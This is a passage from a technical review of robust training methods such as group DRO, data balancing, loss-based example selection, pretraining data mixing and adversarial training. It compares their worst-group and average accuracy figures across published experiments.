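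| Dataset | Average: ERM | Average: equal sampling | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: equal sampling | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO still raises the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On Waterbirds, this drop more than doubles the average error rate for images that resemble the training mix, from 3.0% to 6.5%. Equal sampling achieves most of the gain on the two image datasets but slightly lowers the worst group's accuracy on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasizes the rare group there, at the expense of the others.

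### Adjusting for group size

Group DRO equalizes training losses, but small groups tend to do worse on new data than on training data. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy dropped from training to test by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing groups, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm then keeps prioritizing the small group even after its training loss falls below the other groups' losses.

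On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points and average accuracy hardly changed. On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best. At C = 4, the method overcompensated, so the small groups did better and the large ones worse.

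Group labels do not have to be exact. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with average-loss training.

### Plain data balancing

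Idrissi and colleagues tested whether group DRO does better than simply balancing the data, which they did in two ways. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Equal sampling keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which a classifier must recognize toxic online comments that may mention particular social groups. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

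| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as equal sampling and slightly less than subsampling, at 82.2%. Subsampling does surprisingly well on Waterbirds, where it trains on four groups of 56 images, less than 5% of the training set. Subsampling also ran about seven times as fast as group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues take these results as a reason to question both the methods and the benchmarks, which may be too easy.

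Subsampling also depends less on penalties and early stopping. When Idrissi and colleagues trained without either, its mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. This fits the earlier result for linear models, where changing an example's weight doesn't affect where training ends up, but removing the example can.

Their proposed explanation for MultiNLI is that the spurious correlation there is mild. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the pairs, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling would leave 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, and the harm from losing that much data outweighs the benefit of removing a weak correlation. Equal sampling has a similar problem when training stops after a few passes, because the model sees only part of the large groups. Group DRO can limit the extra weight on rare pairs to what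 their loss requires.

The size of group DRO's advantage also depends on the baseline. On the worst CelebA group, average-loss training reached 79.7% with Idrissi and colleagues' search over settings, compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' study. Group DRO scored within about two points of 88% in both studies. Its advantage was therefore 7 points in Idrissi and colleagues' study and 41 in Sagawa and colleagues', almost entirely because the average-loss results differed.

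### Which kinds of imbalance the methods help with

The largest comparison is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, who trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They describe each example by its class, which the model must predict, and by an attribute such as a background or a patient's sex. They distinguish four ways in which training data can differ from test data:

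- In a **spurious correlation**, an attribute predicts the class in the training data but not in the test data.
- **Class imbalance** means that some classes are much rarer in training.
- **Attribute imbalance** means that some attributes are much rarer in training, whatever the class.
- Attribute generalization is needed when some attributes in the test data never occur in training.

In the main experiments, the methods had no attribute labels, so group DRO treated each class as a group. Overall, the methods improved worst-group accuracy for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance, and results got worse for unseen attributes. One large gain was on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with a strong class imbalance, where group DRO over classes raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%.

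Yang and colleagues also tested where in the network balancing helps. They split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and balanced the training of one or the other. Balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, but did not raise it for attribute imbalance. Balancing the feature extractor raised it by 1.1 points for attribute imbalance and slightly lowered the other results. So for spurious correlations and class imbalance, the network has often already learned the features it needs but uses them badly. No form of balancing helped with attributes absent from training.

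Group DRO looks better when it can use the real groups. Each pair of figures in the following table gives worst-group accuracy, first for average-loss training and then for group DRO. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs in different settings, MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays, and NICO++ contains images of objects in several contexts, some of which are missing from training.

| Dataset | Main kinds of shift | Attributes unknown | Attributes known |
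|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 → 68.3 | 62.6 → 89.0 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 → 83.1 | 82.6 → 85.6 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 → 64.1 | 66.8 → 76.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 → 67.4 | 68.9 → 74.4 |
| NICO++ | Unseen attributes | 35.0 → 31.1 | 37.6 → 37.8 |

Yang and colleagues intended the figures with known attributes to show each method's best possible performance, and chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The figures are therefore somewhat optimistic for both methods. Even so, group DRO gained 9.2 and 5.5 points with the labels on the two datasets with only attribute imbalance, and lost points on both without them. The weak results for attribute imbalance thus seem to come at least partly from not knowing which examples belong to the rare groups. Labels made no difference to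 the worst group on NICO++ because that group has no training examples to weight.

Across the benchmark, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision for their worst class, where precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct. On CelebA with known groups, average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.4% under group DRO, and the worst class's precision from 76.4% to 61.5%. The model's confidence also became a less accurate guide to whether it was right. Yang and colleagues consider this trade-off alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis, where a model that misses fewer cases may produce many more false positives.

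Better pretraining can improve worst-group accuracy without reweighting. Yang and colleagues trained one image network on Waterbirds with average loss, starting from different pretraining datasets. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. The datasets also differ in content and labeling, so size may not fully explain the improvement.

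### Group labels for choosing the model

In these experiments, group DRO uses group labels to set the weights, and researchers use the labels on validation data to choose the penalty, the learning rate and when to stop training. Most of the results above involve this use of validation labels, even for average-loss training.

When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of using group labels, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 17.2 for equal sampling, 10.4 for subsampling and 15.6 for average-loss training. Group DRO then reached 65.6%, below the 73.5% of average-loss training with group labels for validation. These figures suggest that a developer who can label only a small sample by group should use it to choose between models.

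Yang and colleagues found a substitute that requires only the class labels every classifier has anyway. They choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. Averaged over their 12 datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 10.2 points below it. On CheXpert, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. The substitute works less well when the hard group is a small part of a class, as with blond men in CelebA, where the gap was 5.0 points.

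### Small and noisy groups

Group DRO raises a group's weight when its loss is high, even if wrong labels are the cause. The problem is worse for small groups because a few unusual or mislabeled examples can dominate their average loss.

Konti and colleagues warn that group DRO may overweight small and noisy groups and so reduce average accuracy. Their own experiment does not show this. They predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year from census records, with six groups defined by race and income. The two smallest groups each made up about 1% of the data. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8.2% to 56.1% and average accuracy from 54.7% to 69.5%. But this average counts all six groups equally. White people with lower incomes are 64% of the data but only a sixth of the average, so the average could easily rise even if accuracy on them fell.

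Their remedy is to treat each group's data as uncertain. Before computing a group's loss, they alter its examples to raise the loss, with a penalty for large changes, and then apply the usual weight update. This raised worst-group accuracy further, to 61.3%, and average accuracy to 71.5%. The worst-group figures varied by 4 to 6 points between the ten runs, so the difference of about 5 points is not large relative to that variation.

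Privacy protection can cause the opposite problem by giving a small group too little influence. Differentially private training limits how much any example can change the model and adds random noise to each step. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) starts from a version of group DRO that draws examples uniformly from the whole dataset and multiplies each example's gradient by q_g N/n_g, where N is the total number of examples. For a waterbird on land with q_g = 0.25, this factor would be about 21. The privacy limit may then shrink the enlarged gradient and undo the weighting.

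Drawing examples uniformly is also noisy because a batch of 128 Waterbirds images would contain, on average, only one or two waterbirds on land, each with a large weight. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues instead draw more examples from groups with high weights and adjust each group's limit to keep the privacy guarantee. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, without losing overall accuracy. Extremely small groups can still be overwhelmed because the privacy guarantee restricts their total contribution.

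A further difficulty arises when the groups in use are new. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, study product and film reviews, where each group consists of one user's reviews and the test users do not appear in training. The worst training user need not resemble the worst test user, so concentrating on one may teach the model little about the other. Their method ranks the training groups by accuracy after each pass, starting with rank r = 0 for the worst, and gives the groups up to a cutoff C a weight of

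log₂(C + 2) / log₂(r + 2).

All other groups have a weight of 1. With C = 14, the worst group has a weight of 4, the third worst has a weight of 2, and the weight falls to 1 at the fifteenth. No group can dominate training, however high its loss. Liu and colleagues report that this weighting generalized better than the methods they compared it with, including group DRO.

### Mixing text for pretraining

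Pretraining data for language models also comes in known groups, or domains, such as web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and computer code. Developers choose how much of each to include, and when a model makes a single pass over the data, this choice affects what it learns.

Some kinds of text are hard to predict even for a very good model, so Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, apply group DRO to excess loss instead of raw loss. Their method has three stages:

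1. They train a small reference model on an initial mixture of domains.
2. They train a second small model with group DRO. The weight update uses the amount by which this model's loss exceeds the reference model's loss, and treats negative differences as zero.
3. They average the domain weights over this second run and train a large model on text in those proportions, using ordinary average-loss training.

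Suppose the second model has losses of 3.0 on one domain and 1.5 on another, while the reference model has losses of 2.9 and 1.1. Group DRO on raw loss would give more weight to the first domain. *DoReMi* gives more weight to the second, because the excess loss is 0.4 there and only 0.1 on the first. Excess loss estimates regret, using the reference model as a proxy for the best achievable model.

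In *DoReMi*, Xie and colleagues used small models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mixture for a model with 8 billion. The data came from the Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. Compared with the Pile's default mixture, the chosen mixture raised average few-shot accuracy (measured with a few solved examples in the prompt) by 6.5 points. It also reached the default mixture's final accuracy with 2.6 times fewer training steps. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved in every domain, including those that received less weight.

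So emphasizing some domains did not harm the others in this case. The new mixture raised the share of general web text from about 11% to about 61%, and diverse web text may teach a model much that is useful in other domains. Xie and colleagues did not obtain the same gains when, instead of excess loss, they used only the second model's own loss, which favors the hardest domains.

The size of the gain depends on the mixture used for comparison. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several methods for choosing mixtures, including *DoReMi*, with stratified sampling, which takes equal amounts from each domain. They trained smaller models on six sets of domains and measured average test perplexity. None of the existing methods consistently beat stratified sampling, and some results were up to 6.9 perplexity points worse.

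The two findings are compatible, since they use different baselines, model sizes and measures. People chose the Pile's default mixture by hand, and it may be easier to improve on than equal shares. However, *Aioli* identifies a weakness in how *DoReMi* chooses its weights. *DoReMi* in effect assumes that a domain's loss depends only on how much text from that domain the model sees, although text from one domain often helps with another. The *Aioli* method estimates these effects during training and adjusts the mixture accordingly. It beat stratified sampling on all six sets, though only by about 0.3 perplexity points on average.

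Later comparisons also favor simple mixtures. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine existing ways to choose a mixture, with limited computing power and with limited data. Rules based only on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each source did better than mixtures chosen by hand or learned by an algorithm. Held and colleagues improved on these rules by adding estimates of each source's usefulness from small training runs. These estimates depend on what a source's text teaches the model, which may have little to do with how high the model's loss is on that text.

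## Experiments that pick hard examples by the model's own errors

Group DRO and data balancing both need training examples sorted into groups. Without those groups, a developer can still give more weight to the examples the model gets wrong. In the following experiments, an example usually counts as hard if the current model, or an earlier one, misclassifies it or has a high loss on it. Giving these examples more weight works well when the model can learn something useful from most of them, but it can fail badly when many are mislabeled. Several methods try to separate the useful hard examples from the mislabeled ones.

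### Object detection

An object detector finds and names the objects in a photograph. Many detectors classify thousands of candidate regions in each image, nearly all of which show only background. Since at least the mid-1990s, researchers have dealt with this imbalance by training a detector, collecting the background regions it mistakes for objects, and retraining it with those added.

Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, adapted this idea to neural networks that learn from a small batch at a time. One step of their method works as follows:

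1. Take two images, which have about 4,000 candidate regions between them.
2. Compute the current model's loss on every region.
3. Where regions overlap heavily, keep only the one with the highest loss, so that a single mistake does not fill the batch.
4. Train on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss.

The baseline drew 128 regions mostly at random, with objects in a quarter of them. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, hard example mining raised mean average precision from 67.2% to 69.9%. Average precision falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The four kinds with the lowest baseline scores (potted plants, bottles, chairs and boats) gained between 5 and 9 points. Only airplanes and sofas got worse, by about 3 points each. Training on 2,048 regions per step, with no preference for hard ones, reached 68.7%.

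Focal loss keeps every region but shrinks the loss on easy ones. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, replace the usual loss, −log p, with

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p.

Setting γ = 0 gives the usual loss. With γ = 2, the loss shrinks by a factor of 100 at p = 0.9, by a factor of 4 at p = 0.5, and by only a fifth at p = 0.1. Without this reduction, many small losses can outweigh a few large ones. If an image has 100,000 background regions with p = 0.99 and ten hard regions with p = 0.1, the easy regions contribute about 1,005 to the usual loss and the hard ones 23. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the easy regions contribute 0.1 and the hard ones about 19.

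On COCO, a larger detection benchmark, the best fixed weighting of objects against background reached an average precision of 31.1. Focal loss reached 34.0 with γ = 2 and 32.2 with γ = 5. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0, and the best version of online hard example mining reached 32.8. Unlike focal loss, mining discards the easy regions completely.

Emphasizing hard regions improves the overall score here because the model has little left to learn from the easy ones. A robust loss gives less weight to examples with large errors in case they are outliers, and Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite. Focal loss therefore relies on most of the hard examples being valid.

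### CVaR over examples and Just Train Twice

CVaR training can treat each example as a separate task and minimize the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. In theory, this protects groups that nobody has labeled, because any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data cannot have a higher average loss than those examples. To cover the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, α would have to be about 0.012.

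*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compared CVaR training with a simpler method. The simpler method first trains a model on average loss and stops early, before the model can fit the rare examples. It then adds extra copies of every training example that this model misclassified, and trains a new model on the enlarged dataset. Each pair of figures in the following table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. Only group DRO used group labels for the training data.

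| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR over examples | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing about three quarters of the gap to group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. On CelebA, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points but lowered average accuracy by 13. It gained little on the other datasets.

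The first model's errors served as a rough substitute for group labels. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images but 19% of the images that the first model misclassified. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.0%. So the benefit came from giving more weight to the right groups, and it mattered little which images within a group received it.

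CVaR training found these groups less reliably because it selects new examples at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected images varied between 1% and 10% during training. Just Train Twice had a similar problem when Liu and colleagues frequently updated the set of misclassified images during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 88.6% with an update every 50.

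Both methods still need some group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Average-loss training did better than this on both datasets when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. But a small labeled sample was enough on Waterbirds, where 119 validation images with group labels worked as well as the full validation set.

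### Mislabeled examples also have high loss

A high loss shows only that the model's prediction differs from the label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training images have wrong labels and a model recognizes the true class 95% of the time. It will disagree with the label on about 95 of the mislabeled images and 45 of the others, so about two thirds of its apparent errors are labeling errors. If the model improves to 99%, that share rises above 90%. Putting more weight on high-loss examples therefore becomes riskier as the model becomes more accurate.

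Mindermann and colleagues deliberately switched labels in the earlier experiment, but they also found a milder version of the problem in natural data. Clothing-1M contains over a million photographs of clothes collected from the web, many with wrong labels. Training on the 10% of examples with the highest loss in each large batch reached 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for uniform sampling.

Just Train Twice has the same weakness in principle, because it adds copies of every example the first model gets wrong, including mislabeled ones.

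### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) argue in *DORO* that outliers are a direct cause of the poor and unstable results of CVaR training. CVaR training on the COMPAS records became stable after they removed the 1,000 records with the highest loss. To test their explanation, they then switched 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. CVaR training became inaccurate and unstable again, while average-loss training got only slightly worse.

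Their remedy, DORO, discards the examples with the highest losses, a small share ε of each batch, and applies CVaR to the rest. With a batch of 1,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it drops the ten examples with the highest losses and trains on the next 99.

On CelebA, this time with 16 overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for average-loss training, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for DORO with CVaR. On CivilComments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, though with margins of error of 2 to 4 points. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points to 4.0, still well above the 0.7 for average-loss training.

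DORO cannot distinguish an outlier from a rare but valid example. If a group's share of the data is smaller than ε, DORO could discard the whole group. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss of the worst group, if every group makes up at least a share α of the data, is at most the larger of two numbers. One is three times the DORO objective, and the other is

(3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. If α and ε are both 0.01, this comes to about 30σ. The guarantee is then empty, because the average loss of a group that size can never exceed σ/√α, or 10σ.

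The theory also suggests setting α to the smallest group's share of the data, which is about 0.8% in CelebA. But DORO did best with α = 0.25, about thirty times as large. This fits the earlier estimate that CVaR becomes very noisy when α is small.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO's training algorithm because nobody has proved that it converges. The algorithm can fail even at estimating an average from data with outliers.

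Kumar and colleagues use a gentler method, which gives each example a weight that rises with its loss but caps the weight so that no outlier can dominate a training step. They report that this raised BERT's average score on a set of language tasks by 1.9 points and an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by 1.0 point. These gains in average performance fit the earlier result on very mild reweighting.

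### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Mindermann and colleagues proposed a method called RHO-LOSS (for "reducible holdout loss") that estimates how much of an example's loss more training could remove. They train a reference model on separate data and compute its loss on every training example once. At each step, they draw a large random batch and train on the tenth with the highest value of

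score = current model's loss − reference model's loss.

Suppose a mislabeled image has a loss of 4.0 under the current model and 3.8 under the reference model, which cannot predict the wrong label either. Its score is the difference, 0.2. A correctly labeled image the current model has not learned yet might have losses of 2.0 and 0.3, for a score of 1.7. RHO-LOSS therefore favors the correctly labeled image, even though choosing by loss alone would favor the mislabeled one. An image the model has already learned gets a low score because its current loss is low. *DoReMi* uses the same subtraction to weight whole domains of text.

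The following table adds RHO-LOSS to the earlier comparison and gives final accuracy in percent. In the noisy versions, about 10% of the training labels are wrong.

| Dataset | Uniform sampling | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 85 | 28 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 50 | 4 | 60 |

On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS reached 72% accuracy, compared with 70% for uniform sampling. It matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling in about one eighteenth of the training steps, averaged over several kinds of network. The reference model can be small and fairly inaccurate; the one for Clothing-1M was right only 62% of the time.

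Counting only training steps overstates the method's efficiency, however, because it leaves out three extra computations that *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists: training the reference model, running it once on all the training data, and computing the current model's loss on each large batch. Developers can reuse the results of the first two across many training runs, but they must repeat the third at every step. In one Clothing-1M comparison that included the reference model's computation, RHO-LOSS needed 2.7 times fewer arithmetic operations than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy.

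RHO-LOSS aims to improve average performance and may neglect rare groups. Mindermann and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes supplied 80% of the images. Selecting by loss picked more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did, while RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer. The reference model had seen few images from those classes, so its loss on them was high, and subtracting that loss lowered their scores much as it does for noisy examples. Mindermann and colleagues suggest training the reference model on balanced data if all groups matter equally.

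### How much data there is

Whether hard examples are worth keeping also depends on the size of the dataset. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied data pruning, which discards part of a dataset before training. In their mathematical model, a "teacher" divides random points into two classes with a straight boundary, and a "student" learns the boundary from labeled points. The points closest to the boundary are the hardest.

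When there are many points per student parameter, keeping only the hardest works much better than keeping a random selection. When there are few, keeping the hardest is worse than random, and keeping the easiest is best. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy points show roughly where the boundary is, while hard points show its details, which help only a student that has already learned the boundary's rough position. They found the same reversal when training an image network on subsets of CIFAR-10.

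Nobody knows the true boundary, so developers judge difficulty with a preliminary model, whose errors limit how much data they can usefully discard. If the preliminary model's boundary is off by 10 degrees, the theory predicts no further benefit from keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

On ImageNet, the best measures of difficulty let Sorscher and colleagues discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, but most measures did worse. All of them increased the imbalance between classes, which reduced accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the classes. They could discard much more data when fine-tuning a network already trained on a larger image collection. Fine-tuning it on a tenth of CIFAR-10 worked as well as fine-tuning it on the whole dataset.

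*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that rank examples by a score are generally unsuitable for heavy pruning, when 30% or less of the data remains. But Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts the largest savings from heavy pruning.

A developer can instead keep all the data and change only the order. Curriculum learning starts with easy examples, and the reverse starts with hard ones. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, compared both with random orderings on standard image datasets. Order made little difference in ordinary training. Starting with easy examples helped when training was short or the labels were noisy, but starting with hard ones did not.

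### When the model is too small

In *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, Holland and Hamada (2024) asked whether worst-case training still works when the hardest examples are not the rarest. They tested SharpDRO, which combines average-loss training with a version of group DRO. SharpDRO groups images by corruption level, so every training image must be labeled with its level.

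Holland and Hamada added random noise to images at one of six levels, from none to severe. In one version of the data, severe noise was rare; in another, all levels were equally common; and in a third, severe noise was the most common. They averaged accuracy over the six levels, giving each level equal weight.

With a large network, how often each noise level appeared had little effect on any method. Network size mattered far more. When Holland and Hamada used a small network with two convolutional layers, SharpDRO did far worse than average-loss training, even when severe noise was rare. Their own method, which uses CVaR and needs no noise labels, also did worse than average-loss training, but by much less.

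Their explanation is that the small network has similar losses at all noise levels, so chance largely determines which level counts as the worst at a given step. SharpDRO may also emphasize images that are too corrupted for a small network to learn anything general from.

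## Experiments with adversarially altered inputs

The methods described so far select hard examples from a fixed dataset, whereas adversarial training creates new ones. It slightly changes each training image in the way that most increases the current model's loss, then trains the model on the result. Such images hardly ever occur in ordinary use, so training on them is an extreme form of oversampling. It usually makes an image classifier much more accurate on images altered this way but less accurate on unaltered ones. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this loss of accuracy, and they imply different remedies.

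### The training objective

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the objective as

min over θ of the average over training examples (x, y) of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an image, y is its label and δ is a change to its pixels. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or about 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which people can hardly see. Within each image this is minimax training, but the images themselves all count equally, as in average-loss training. The inputs need not be images (safety training for language models uses adversarial prompts), but most of the theory concerns small changes to pixels.

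Nobody can try every permitted change, so developers approximate the inner maximum with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). With typical settings, one training step works as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to that limit.
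4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has changed ten times.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to lower its loss on the altered image.

The inner search slows training, typically by a factor of more than ten according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019).

Standard accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is its accuracy after an attacker has altered each image to fool that model. A weak attack misses many alterations that would have fooled the model, so it makes robust accuracy look higher than it is.

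### The cost on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100 | 100 |
| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2 | 87.3 |
| Robust accuracy, training images | not reported | 100 |
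| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5 | 45.8 |

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 42.3 points, but it also raises the error rate on unaltered images from 4.8% to 12.7%. If all errors are equally bad, it reduces total errors only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the inputs. Few systems face that many attacks. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues note in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a self-driving car will mostly meet regular street signs and rarely adversarial ones. In such uses, adversarial training is worthwhile only if successful attacks do much more harm than ordinary mistakes.

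Raghunathan and colleagues' network was large enough to classify every training image correctly with and without alterations, as the table shows, so its size doesn't explain the cost there. Network size can still matter in other cases. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained networks of several sizes for 100 epochs. The networks easily fit the original images but hardly reached zero error on the altered ones. With ε doubled to 16/255, they struggled to fit even the original images.

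### A conflict that more data cannot remove

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs may be unavoidable, and prove that it is for a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One reliable feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for standard accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

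An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. The classifier that averages them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the reliable feature, which is always close to +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. If its standard error is e, its robust accuracy is at most 19e, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. In 5% of unaltered examples, the reliable feature is wrong and only the weak features indicate the right class. A classifier that errs on 1% of all examples can err on at most a fifth of these, so when the two kinds of feature disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. An attack creates the same disagreement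 in the 95% of examples where the reliable feature is right, and the classifier usually follows the weak features there too, although the attack has made them indicate the wrong class.

More data would not remove the conflict, because the classifier cannot distinguish inputs an attacker has altered from unaltered ones. It must use one rule for both, much like the earlier model with a single adjustable number.

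### Real image classes are far apart

Yang and colleagues doubt that real images present such a conflict. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual ε of 0.031. The ratio was smallest in a dataset of house numbers, where the minimum distance was still about three times ε after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images.

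They prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this well separated. Suppose every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other. The classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. The problem in Tsipras and colleagues' proof lacks this separation because its bell curves overlap.

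Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification, but their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and their classifier requires knowing every possible image of each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against assuming that a robust classifier can be learned just because one exists. It describes a family of problems, each with a perfectly robust classifier. An algorithm can reach perfect standard accuracy on each problem by learning from data, but that does not imply that any algorithm can learn the robust classifier.

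Tsipras and colleagues also argue that, even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, current models may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, which adversarial training prevents them from using.

### Too few training examples

Raghunathan and colleagues show that adversarial training can reduce standard accuracy when data are limited, even if one model would do well on both standard and adversarial inputs. This explanation is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result.

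In one example, a model must predict a number y from a number x. The true function is a staircase that rounds x to the nearest whole number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and an adversary may shift them slightly in either direction without changing the right answer. With 40 training examples, ordinary training fits a nearly straight line, which is accurate at the whole numbers. Adversarial training has to make the curve flat around each training point. The resulting curve has steps at the training points but predicts poorly at whole numbers missing from the data.

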